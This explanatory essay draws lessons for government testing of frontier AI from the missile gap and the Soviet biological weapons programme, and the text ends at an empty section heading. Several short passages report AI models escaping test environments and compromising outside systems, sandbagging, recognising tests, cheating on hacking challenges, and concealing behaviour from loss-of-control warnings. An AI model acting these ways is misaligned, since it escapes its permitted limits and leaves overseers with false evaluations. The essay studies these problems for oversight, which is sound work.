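# Lessons from past intelligence failures for government assessment of frontier AI

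## How a state estimates a capability it cannot see

An intelligence estimate is a government's reasoned judgment about something it cannot observe directly, such as how many missiles a rival has deployed or what goes on inside a closed laboratory. Some of these judgments have been badly wrong. In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles, when it had only a handful. Through the 1970s and 1980s Western agencies missed most of a huge Soviet programme to make biological weapons. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear effort. Reviewers later examined these cases, and governments have declassified much of what they wrote.

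Officials now face a similar task with frontier models, the AI systems at or near the highest general ability of their time. They want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They often have to judge from short tests, from what the developer tells them or, with foreign models, from outside. The assessed party, meaning whoever the government is trying to judge, may be a foreign state, an AI developer or, where it can affect its own test, the model itself.

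### How an estimate is made

In the United States, the most formal estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint judgment of the country's intelligence agencies on one question. The agencies collect reports from human sources, intercepted signals, overhead pictures, and foreign media and websites. Analysts in each agency work out what the material means, and the NIE combines their views. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describe similar steps. A policymaker or a committee of Congress asks for an estimate, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, authorises it. (Before 2005 the head of the CIA had this role.) The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, circulates terms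 of reference, which define the questions and divide up the drafting. A lead drafter writes a draft, experts in the other agencies comment on it, and their representatives meet to argue over the wording. After the heads of the agencies have considered the result and the Director has approved it, it goes to the President, senior officials and the two intelligence committees of Congress.

An agency that still disagrees with an estimate can record its view in the text or in a footnote. Kent (1975), a history of the estimating process by the CIA official Sherman Kent, treats this right to dissent as indispensable because agencies would otherwise have compromised on platitudes. A CIA list of safeguards includes both this right and the exclusion of policymakers from the analysis.

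Agreement among agencies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all have read the same few reports. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that the analysts who draft a National Intelligence Estimate are usually the same ones whose earlier work it draws on, and that it includes little outside opinion.

Vague wording can also hide disagreement among the people who produce an estimate. In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent and a colleague then asked the members of the board responsible for the estimate, all of whom had approved that wording, what odds they had meant. One put the chance of an attack at about 80 per cent, another at 20 per cent, and the rest fell in between.

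Speed also matters. According to Kent, an ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and the large papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. The agencies produced the 2002 estimate on Iraq in about four weeks. Some estimates were followed by a post-mortem, a review of what evidence was missing or how the judgment went wrong.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask how dangerous a rival is may have any of four questions in mind.

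| Question | For a weapons programme | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What can the party do now? | Can its engineers enrich uranium? | Can the model find and exploit an unknown software flaw? |
| What has it built? | How many warheads does it hold? | Which models has the developer trained, and how many copies can it run? |
| What does it intend? | Would its leaders build or use a bomb? | Will the developer release the model, and to whom? |
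| What could it do by a later date? | Could it have a bomb in five years? | What could its next model do in a year? |

Good evidence on one of these can be poor evidence on the others. A photograph of a finished factory shows what a state has built, and perhaps what it could produce, but reveals very little about what its leaders have decided to do with it.

The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq combined a claim about existing weapons with a conditional forecast in a single sentence. It stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons" and that, if left unchecked, Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The 2007 estimate on Iran separated current activity from intentions more clearly. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at a minimum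 keeping open the option to develop such weapons. A halt in activity does not establish what the leadership wants or how quickly it could resume. The government nevertheless published the key judgments during a diplomatic effort, and the Congressional Research Service reports a growing view that public summaries lose some of the classified text's nuances.

### Secrecy, dependence and incentives

Three distortions recur in the historical cases and in the testing of AI. They often occur together, but each calls for a different remedy.

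Secrecy is the most familiar reason a state cannot see a capability. The assessed party hides what it has or does not publish it. Holz's commentary in *Science*, *Who checks what AI can do?*, gives the recent example of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed that research models had got out of their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

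A government's secrecy about its own capabilities can also mislead its decision-makers. In late 1990, American intelligence assessments predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely on that basis, but the ground war ended in days. A former staff member quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that the Senate's intelligence committee had never received information about the United States' own forces, including the planned use of stealth aircraft. The senators had therefore treated information about one side's forces as enough to judge how the war would go.

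Dependence on the assessed party means that the assessor needs that party's data, access or cooperation to form a judgment. The degree of dependence varies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on what states declare. But *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency compares those declarations with its own inspections and with other material, such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other states. To go undetected, a false declaration has to be consistent with all of these sources. AI testers seldom have so much to compare. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside researchers who often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on its use, and who reach the cap before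 they can run a large evaluation.

Institutional incentives influence the people who write the estimate. The Congressional Research Service warns that agency perspectives can shape an NIE when a judgment about a threat affects the size and equipment of American forces. Kent saw this himself when the US Air Force wanted money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft and would dissent from any suggestion that the Soviets had little interest in one. He allowed that it might be unfair to infer that the Air Force dissented to get the money, since officers who had spent their careers in a service sincerely equated its strength with the nation's safety. The same loyalties encourage mirror-imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks and chooses as one's own side would. Kent wrote that for a time the Air Force would have dissented from an estimate that the Soviets might be considering mobile intercontinental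 missiles, because its own leaders had decided that a rail-mobile system was impractical.

Politicisation can also bend an estimate towards what policymakers want to hear, whether they ask for this or analysts anticipate it. It is hard to prove after the fact. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes the dispute over Iraq, in which some critics blamed the agencies for exaggerating the threat and others argued that White House pressure had led intelligence leaders to inflate it.

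### When a search finds nothing

Much of the difficulty arises when an assessor looks for a capability and does not find it. How strongly that result suggests the capability is absent depends on the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found the capability if it existed.

Suppose that, before the search, the assessor gives the capability a probability *p* of existing, and that the search has a detection probability *d*. Suppose also that the search never raises a false alarm. It can then come up empty in two ways. Either the capability exists and the search missed it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or the capability does not exist, with probability 1 − *p*. The two add up to 1 − *pd*, so the probability that the capability exists after an empty search is

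*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If an assessor starts at even odds, the capability exists in 50 of every 100 cases. A weak search, with a 20% chance of detecting a capability that exists (*d* = 0.2), finds 10 of those 50 and misses 40. It also finds nothing in the 50 cases where the capability is absent, so the capability exists in 40 of the 90 cases where the search finds nothing, or about 44%. A strong search with *d* = 0.9 misses only 5, which lowers that figure to 5 of 55, or about 9%. Reporting only that a search found nothing does not distinguish between these two results.

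The starting belief matters too. An analyst who begins at 90% is still at about 88% after the weak search, while a colleague who begins at 10% ends at about 8%, and both may feel that the empty result confirms their view. But if the search produces no false alarms, an empty result can never raise the probability. An analyst who argues that the other side must be hiding its weapons well, since nobody has found any, may be right that *d* is close to zero. If so, the analyst has learned almost nothing from the search, and the belief has to rest on other evidence.

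Repeating a search helps if the attempts are independent. Each empty search multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that a search would find the capability if it existed. About ten independent weak searches therefore lower the odds as much as one strong search. If the same hiding place or false document would defeat all ten, they lower the odds little more than one weak search would. Nobody knows *d* exactly, and the assessed party has a strong incentive to keep it low.

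### What a frontier model evaluation is

In a model evaluation, testers give an AI model a set of tasks and score what it does. To measure hacking ability, they may use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Developers usually run the first tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes internal teams that check whether a model crosses a threshold tied to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Crossing the threshold triggers further safeguards.

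A low score, like a search that finds nothing, may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools and enough computing time. Weak elicitation lowers *d*, the chance that the test would catch a real capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the safety reports that developers publish with new models and found that all of them were weak on the details of elicitation conditions. Without those details, an outside reader can see the score but has little basis for estimating *d*.

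The assessed party can also lower *d* on purpose by sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by a model or by the developer who presents it. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluations which ignore such strategic behaviour are likely to become uninformative. If that happened, *d* would fall towards zero even though the tests still produced scores.

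Tests can also indicate an ability that a model lacks, which breaks the assumption of no false alarms. CAISI, an American government testing centre, searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating and found that some models had looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges on the internet, and others had crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about. A high score obtained this way overstates the model's skill. If a test has *d* = 0.9 but also gives a false alarm in one in five cases where the ability is absent, a positive result raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 82%, rather than to 100%.

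The same centre, part of the US Commerce Department, is now called CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign systems. The centre recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government. Public bodies face some of the same difficulties as private testers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* names the American centre among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous tests.

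### Earlier comparisons between AI and intelligence failures

Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from this history, and the lesson tends to depend on the case they choose. Those who start from the missile gap warn against alarm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) used that case to question talk of an "AI gap" with China, and added that software may be harder to verify than traditional military hardware. It also cited the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a state could fake AI advances fairly easily and so lure others into costly attempts to match them. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) likewise placed the "artificial intelligence gap" among American anxieties dating back to the Cold War.

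In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, compares recent incidents with AI agents to the warnings before the September 11 attacks. She proposes a council of AI company leaders and intelligence officials that would meet weekly and write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible scenarios and the evidence for and against them. The council would bring scattered evidence together sooner, but it would still rely on the companies for much of its information.

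The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* makes a similar complaint about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled Washington in the winter of 2024–25. Chinese newspapers had profiled the company since 2023, and private analysts were already writing about it. There is weaker evidence that the agencies failed to warn, since the charge rests mainly on senior officials saying they were surprised. The article concedes that classified work makes it difficult to know what the agencies had seen.

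*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts "indications and warning", a method in which intelligence analysts decide in advance what signs would precede a threat and then watch for them. It lists seven signs that operators may be losing control of an AI system, including deception and efforts to avoid shutdown. Its warning levels run from 0, with no signs anywhere, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Writing the list beforehand makes it harder to explain away each sign as it appears. But a model that conceals its behaviour would keep the warning level low, so a low level, like any search that finds nothing, does not rule out a threat.

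Arms control offers another precedent, because inspectors there have long had to check the claims of parties with a motive to cheat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is cautiously optimistic about building verification mechanisms into the chips that developers use for very large computing runs, but finds algorithms and data harder to track. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other directly. They propose continuous monitoring of computing power as the first layer of an AI treaty, with site visits as a backstop. They also note that the comparison is limited, because a chemical weapons inspector can check for sarin, which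 has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, under rules that would need continual revision as models change every 6 to 24 months.

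## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap was a widespread belief in Washington from 1957 to 1961 that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy and how soon, and for nearly four years their estimates were far too high. In August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 500 in 1961 or 1962. In mid-1961 the Soviets had four operational launchers, according to an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

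### What the agencies knew in 1957

The agencies had already made a similar mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air display in 1955, Western observers thought they saw at least 20 of a new Soviet heavy bomber, the Bison, and analysts inferred that up to 40 might exist. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stand in different formations. Projections climbed to 500 bombers before CIA economists studied the tail numbers in photographs. The last two digits ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with nothing in between, so the factory was building in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint, argues that Air Force intelligence then changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

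Evidence on missiles was even thinner. On 12 March 1957, five months before the Soviet ICBM test, the agencies issued CIA's estimate *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, which described positive intelligence on the subject as "minimal". They completed a post-mortem of the estimate nine days later.

The National Security Archive's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57* (1957) reported "an almost complete absence of evidence" on the production and deployment of Soviet missiles and their warheads, and almost no firm evidence that the Soviets were developing an ICBM at all. The estimate had listed nine missile systems that could already be in service, but the agencies had firm evidence of deployment for only one, the anti-aircraft missiles around Moscow. The analysts could say only what levels of production and deployment seemed feasible and reasonable.

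The reviewers asked the agencies to find new ways of collecting evidence and to report progress by 1 September. They also wanted a better method for judging how the Soviets would choose between missiles and other weapons, because nobody had direct evidence of how Soviet planners compared them. By that deadline the Soviets had tested their ICBM, and American officials wanted numbers more urgently than before.

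### The numbers, estimate by estimate

| Date of estimate | Joint view | Separate views of individual agencies |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | First 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959; 500 possible two or at most three years later | None on the numbers |
| August 1958 | First 10 missiles in 1959; 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 | None on the numbers |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 | Army and Navy about 140; Air Force 185 |
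| August 1960 | No agreed figure | For mid-1961: Army and Navy about 50; Air Force about 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers at that time | Army and Navy "a few"; State Department 75–125; Air Force at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time | Air Force about 50 |
| Actual number in mid-1961 | 4 launchers | |

The December estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), followed Sputnik by two months. According to a briefing written the next day, CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), the agencies had previously expected the first Soviet capability in 1960–61, so they had brought the date forward by about two years. They defined that capability as ten prototype missiles in the hands of trained units at completed launch sites, and a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles. A footnote called both definitions arbitrary. The analysts were describing what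 Soviet industry could achieve if it tried, not what Soviet leaders had decided to build.

In August 1958 the agencies moved the first date back to 1959. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* counted at least four and possibly six ICBM tests over the previous year. It judged that Soviet planners wanted a sizeable force as early as practicable, but acknowledged that the agencies had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy one. A footnote repeated that the figures of 100 and 500 had been chosen arbitrarily to illustrate Soviet capacity, not to forecast the Soviet stockpile.

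Soviet tests continued more slowly than the Americans expected. In November 1958 the Hyland panel, a group of outside missile experts, predicted 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it counted 15. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace, and the agencies dropped their suggestion that the Soviets were running a crash programme.

The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, issued in February 1960, was the first to predict how many launchers the Soviets would probably have. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of its range of 140–200 for mid-1961 corresponded to the output of one missile factory and the high end to the output of two, although the range looks like a measurement with a margin of error. Sixteen months later, the agencies still could not identify the factory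 making the missiles.

The analysts also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need for various purposes. They thought 400–500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, but judged that Soviet leaders would not pay for a force that size. In June 1961 they acknowledged that these calculations had relied on American criteria for which targets to hit, how much damage to inflict and how much certainty to demand. This was mirror-imaging, though the analysts did it openly and because they had nothing better to use.

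By August 1960 the US intelligence agencies could not agree on a forecast of Soviet missile launchers. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three illustrative Soviet programmes, and each agency could choose among them. The Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA, preferred the one with 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff favoured a figure between 400 and 700. The agencies also attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate.

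### Firm evidence on tests, weak evidence on deployment

Two documents in CIA's declassified file *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) explain why analysts kept producing figures they distrusted. One is a briefing note that Sherman Kent dictated in February 1961 for the Director's appearances before Congress. The other is a November 1968 study by Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist on Kent's staff during the controversy.

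According to Kent, the agencies knew more about Soviet ICBM testing than about production and deployment. They had monitored the test range, photographed the launch area and, they believed, detected virtually every successful ICBM and space launch. From this they could work out the missile's range, engines, guidance and likely warhead, and many American scientists had checked the results. Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that the analysts would have preferred to make no numerical estimates, but felt they had no choice because the ICBM was such an important threat.

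The difference came partly from geography. A missile test starts from a known range, follows a known path and sends out radio signals that a distant receiver can pick up, but launch sites could be almost anywhere along the Soviet railways between Moscow and Lake Baikal.

Stoertz gave the same account seven years later, that intelligence officers would have preferred not to make quantitative projections but did so because the threat was important and American defence planning put pressure on them. A planner deciding how many missiles to buy, or how quickly to protect bomber bases, needed some assumption about Soviet forces, and would have had to supply one if the agencies had not. But the agencies could have done more to ensure that their projections were presented with a warning about how weak the evidence was.

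Analysts then drew the wrong conclusion about deployment from good evidence on testing. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, flew well. Because the missile seemed reliable, tests continued and the Soviet government had strong reasons to want missiles, analysts expected a large and steady build-up. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and concentrate on a smaller successor. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, depended on railways and used a fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. American analysts knew most of this by 1959. The test data also showed that the missile would be awkward to deploy, but most of the agencies gave this too little weight.

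### What an empty search could show

From 1956 the best pictures of Soviet territory came from the U-2, an American spy plane that flew above the reach of most defences. President Eisenhower worried about the diplomatic risk and stopped flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. According to a declassified table from the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, usable U-2 photographs taken between January 1959 and June 1960 covered 7.5 per cent of the Soviet Union, 13.6 per cent of the area suitable for ICBMs and only 3.6 per cent of the areas analysts had given priority.

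If the Soviets had built a single launch site at a random place in the suitable area, and any photograph of it would have revealed it, the probability of detection would have been 13.6 per cent. An analyst who began at even odds that the site existed would, by the formula for an empty search, still have put the chance at about 46 per cent after the search found nothing. Using the coverage of the priority areas instead, the figure would have been about 49 per cent. The analysts were therefore right to say that the photographs proved almost nothing about whether a single site existed.

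A large force would have been harder to miss. The agencies later judged that a typical launch complex had four or six launchers, so 150 launchers would have required at least 25 complexes. If each complex had an independent 13.6 per cent chance of appearing in a photograph, the chance of seeing at least one was about 97 per cent. If each had a 3.6 per cent chance, the chance of seeing at least one was about 60 per cent. An analyst who initially gave such a force a 50 per cent chance of existing, and then saw no complexes in the photographs, should have lowered that estimate to about 3 per cent at the higher detection rate or 29 per cent at the lower one.

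These calculations overstate the chance of photographing a complex. The Soviets chose sites for concealment, and a photograph from 1959 might have shown only a clearing in a forest. The Air Force also thought the Soviets would group several complexes together. If the 25 complexes stood in six clusters, the chance of photographing at least one would have fallen to between 20 and 58 per cent. Even so, the rule made sense for a handful of launchers but much less for 150.

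The agencies applied the rule anyway. They reasoned, in Stoertz's summary, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". An exhaustive re-examination in 1960 found no operational ICBM unit and no launch site apart from the test range. A National Intelligence Estimate that year nonetheless inferred that series production was under way, based on the time since the first test, the programme's success and the increased rate of firings.

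Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow of the CIA, who led a task force of about 30 analysts on Soviet missiles from April 1960, asked American contractors what a large deployment involved. Inlow calculated that the Soviets might need as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories to field 500 missiles on the schedule in the estimates. Nobody had noticed any sign of such a workforce, and gaps in the photographs could not explain that as easily as they could explain the failure to find a launch site. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, Army intelligence similarly argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

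The dispute was clearest in June 1961, when CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) included a long annex in which each side explained how it interpreted the failure to confirm ICBMs in any of the suspected areas. Analysts had by then examined about 100 of these areas and decided that most of them probably contained no ICBMs. About a dozen remained under consideration, none of them confirmed. In the joint text, the agencies wrote that the lack of evidence could be due either to poor coverage and Soviet security or to a small deployment, and that they could not be sure which.

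The Army and Navy thought the near absence of evidence strengthened their conclusion that the Soviets had deployed few missiles or none. They argued that a missile as large as the SS-6 required so much construction that the United States would have noticed any substantial programme, and that the Soviets had only recently begun what looked like a prototype launch site at the test range. The Air Force replied that coverage was too partial to identify more than a small portion of the sites. It counted six areas with reasonably good evidence and about 20 more that were possible. It had no doubt that others would replace any that proved false, so no number of failed leads could lower its estimate.

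The State Department's intelligence chief argued that policymakers needed to know both the probable size of the Soviet force and the largest size consistent with the evidence, which he put at 200 launchers. His own probable range of 75–125 was far too high, but he was right to distinguish the probable force from the largest possible one. The joint estimate gave only the probable range.

Events supported the Army and Navy. The majority had named Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural as sites that had been operational since about January 1960. The Soviets did deploy the SS-6 at Plesetsk but, according to Parkinson and Potter, they had abandoned construction at Polyarnyy Ural during 1959.

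### Khrushchev's boasts

Soviet secrecy concealed weakness, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exploited that secrecy. From early 1957 Soviet statements made the missile programme seem much more advanced than it was. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. CIA analysts studied the wording of such claims with help from the office that monitored foreign broadcasts, and in a June 1959 paper Proctor and Inlow accepted that mass production had begun.

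Analysts found the boast believable because it matched what they already expected. They thought the Soviets had the capacity and the motive to build a large force, and they had watched the missile fly. Without access to the factories, they could not check the claim. The agencies had almost no evidence of their own on the subject, so they came to treat an unsupported statement from the party they were assessing as evidence.

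A footnote to the June 1961 annex recorded a contrary report, in which several senior Soviet officers connected with missiles described talk of "hundreds" of ICBMs as a pretence meant to impress the West. The same officers expected the Soviet Union to build such a force eventually, which made the report easier to reconcile with the existing view. The annex also mentioned that Khrushchev had privately told officials from Soviet-allied countries that 300 missiles would be enough to destroy the United States. The drafters took this as a sign of the number he had in mind, although he had reason to impress his allies too.

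The Air Force took Soviet efforts to hide the programme as a sign of how important it was to Moscow. But the joint text of the same estimate noted that the Soviet Union had always treated secrecy as a military asset and concealed even routine matters such as the names of its test ranges. If the Soviets would have hidden a small programme as carefully as a large one, analysts could not infer its size from the secrecy.

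### What each service stood to gain

The Air Force operated the American long-range bombers and most of the planned ICBMs, so projections of a large Soviet missile force strengthened its case for more of both. Bird and Bird point out that each military service expected the projections to affect its share of the defence budget, and that the most exaggerated figures came from the service most likely to benefit from them. The Army and Navy, which could lose funding to Air Force missiles, consistently gave the lowest numbers.

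The Air Force also made its view hard to test. In early 1960 it briefed the heads of the other agencies using its own list of suspected launch sites, but did not give the underlying data to the committee responsible for evaluating it. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand a written version. Once the committee had the list, its specialists reviewed about 95 locations. They confirmed the test range, found no other probable site and classed four as possible.

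However, self-interest explains less than it first appears to. In February 1960 the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was 185, within the joint range of 140–200, and even the Army and Navy expected about 140. All of these estimates were too high by a factor of at least 35. The State Department, which had no missiles to buy, usually leaned towards the high side. The Air Force's forecast stood out for the later years, reaching 880 launchers by mid-1964. It justified that figure by arguing that Moscow would settle for nothing short of decisive military superiority, and its officers may well have believed this. Kent's point about sincere loyalty to a service applies to the Army and Navy as well. Whatever the motive behind it, their June 1961 dissent deserves credit because it gave reasons that others could check.

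British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than American analysts did, although both worked from very similar, perhaps identical, raw material. The two groups made different assumptions about what the Soviets were likely to do, and because there was so little evidence on deployment, those assumptions largely determined their estimates.

The British did better on ICBMs, but their assessments of shorter-range missiles were relatively poor for most of the period. American analysts did well on those. In June 1961 they estimated that the Soviets had about 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, and photographs taken that summer supported the figure. Making better assumptions about one weapon did not give either country a better method overall. The comparison does show that the Americans could have drawn a different conclusion about ICBMs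 from the evidence they had.

### Did the estimates cause the panic?

Stoertz argued that the estimates had "contributed" to the missile gap crisis without causing it. He blamed the rapid Soviet advances of 1957, which affected the public, Congress and the analysts, and the habit of comparing estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agencies did not make that comparison as such or publish their figures. He conceded that both defenders and critics of the Eisenhower administration had publicly used the general thrust of the estimates, and sometimes their specific conclusions.

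He was not neutral, because he had worked on the estimates and a senior CIA official had requested the study for the Director to use with the incoming Nixon administration. But the order of events supports part of his case. Sputnik alarmed the public in October 1957, before the special estimate of December, and the agencies moved their own forecast dates earlier in response to the same Soviet successes. Some politicians also wanted higher figures than the agencies would give. In the summer of 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president, complained to the CIA that it was undercounting Soviet tests. His informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, the company that built the American Atlas ICBM.

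Other evidence counts against the denial. The gap was the difference between the projected numbers of Soviet and American missiles, and the Soviet number came from the intelligence estimates. When the agencies wrote that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s, the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Neil McElroy, Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one advantage. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* describes a later White House recording in which President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the issue, suggested that the Eisenhower administration itself had put the idea forward, and asked for someone to study what had happened.

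The comparison was faulty from the start. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* calls it "apples and oranges" because people compared the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number the United States planned to build. The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during this period. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, who had succeeded McElroy, told Congress that the figures would now describe what the Soviets would probably do. This was an improvement, but it made the threat look smaller in an election year. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why the administration had changed its yardstick, and senators questioned Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, until late in the afternoon.

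Stoertz was right that the estimates did not start the alarm, but they supplied a number, which officials repeated without the word "arbitrary". Classification made this worse. The caveats stayed in top-secret footnotes while the conclusions reached the public through testimony and leaks, so outsiders could not find out how little evidence there was.

### How new sources settled the matter

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. His route would have taken him over suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the photographs might have narrowed the dispute a year earlier. Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union, and by October Proctor had reported that he could not foresee a breakthrough.

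The CIA had been trying to launch Corona, a satellite that took photographs and dropped the film back to earth in a capsule. After a long run of failures, a mission in August 1960 returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp, but they covered far more ground. In December another mission photographed Plesetsk.

Evidence from an accident and later tests helped explain why analysts had not found the missiles they expected. In October 1960 a new type of Soviet ICBM exploded at the test range, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The dead included the commander of the Soviet missile forces, whose death Moscow attributed to an air crash. American analysts pieced the story together over several months. Tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a smaller successor to the SS-6 that used storable fuel, which made a large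 SS-6 force seem less likely.

Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, met British and American officers in April 1961. He told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM programme was practically nonexistent, although it would grow. His word alone did not convince the agencies, which had reason to be careful with a single human source. However, his account was consistent with the new missile tests and the lack of launch sites in the photographs.

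The agencies lowered their estimates in steps. In May 1961 the CIA put the Soviet force at 50–100 launchers in a briefing note, but acknowledged that a strict reading of the evidence could give fewer than 50. The June estimate kept the 50–100 range. That summer, satellite photographs showed two ICBM complexes, and according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, officials already considered the June figure "probably too high". They had assumed steady deployment of the first Soviet ICBM, which the evidence no longer supported.

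On 21 September the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* lowered the figure to 10–25. Analysts now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had also learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled the installations at the test range, so they knew what to look for. Both changes raised the probability of detection. Analysts could also now list five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places that nobody had suspected, and they had found that many of the old suspected areas contained nothing.

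The Air Force still dissented, estimating that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies forecast 75–125 for mid-1963, when the Soviets actually had 91.

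## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1973–1992

Western agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, the opposite of their mistake in the missile gap. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Over the next two decades it built the world's largest programme to make them. American agencies suspected from 1980 that Moscow was breaking the treaty, but they and their British counterparts did not learn how large the programme was until late 1989, when the head of one of its institutes defected to Britain.

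No single declassified post-mortem of this failure appears to be public, so historians have had to assemble the record themselves. The fullest account is a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, two American specialists in biological weapons. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the book draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents. The Soviet military's records are still secret. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

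### What the Soviet Union built

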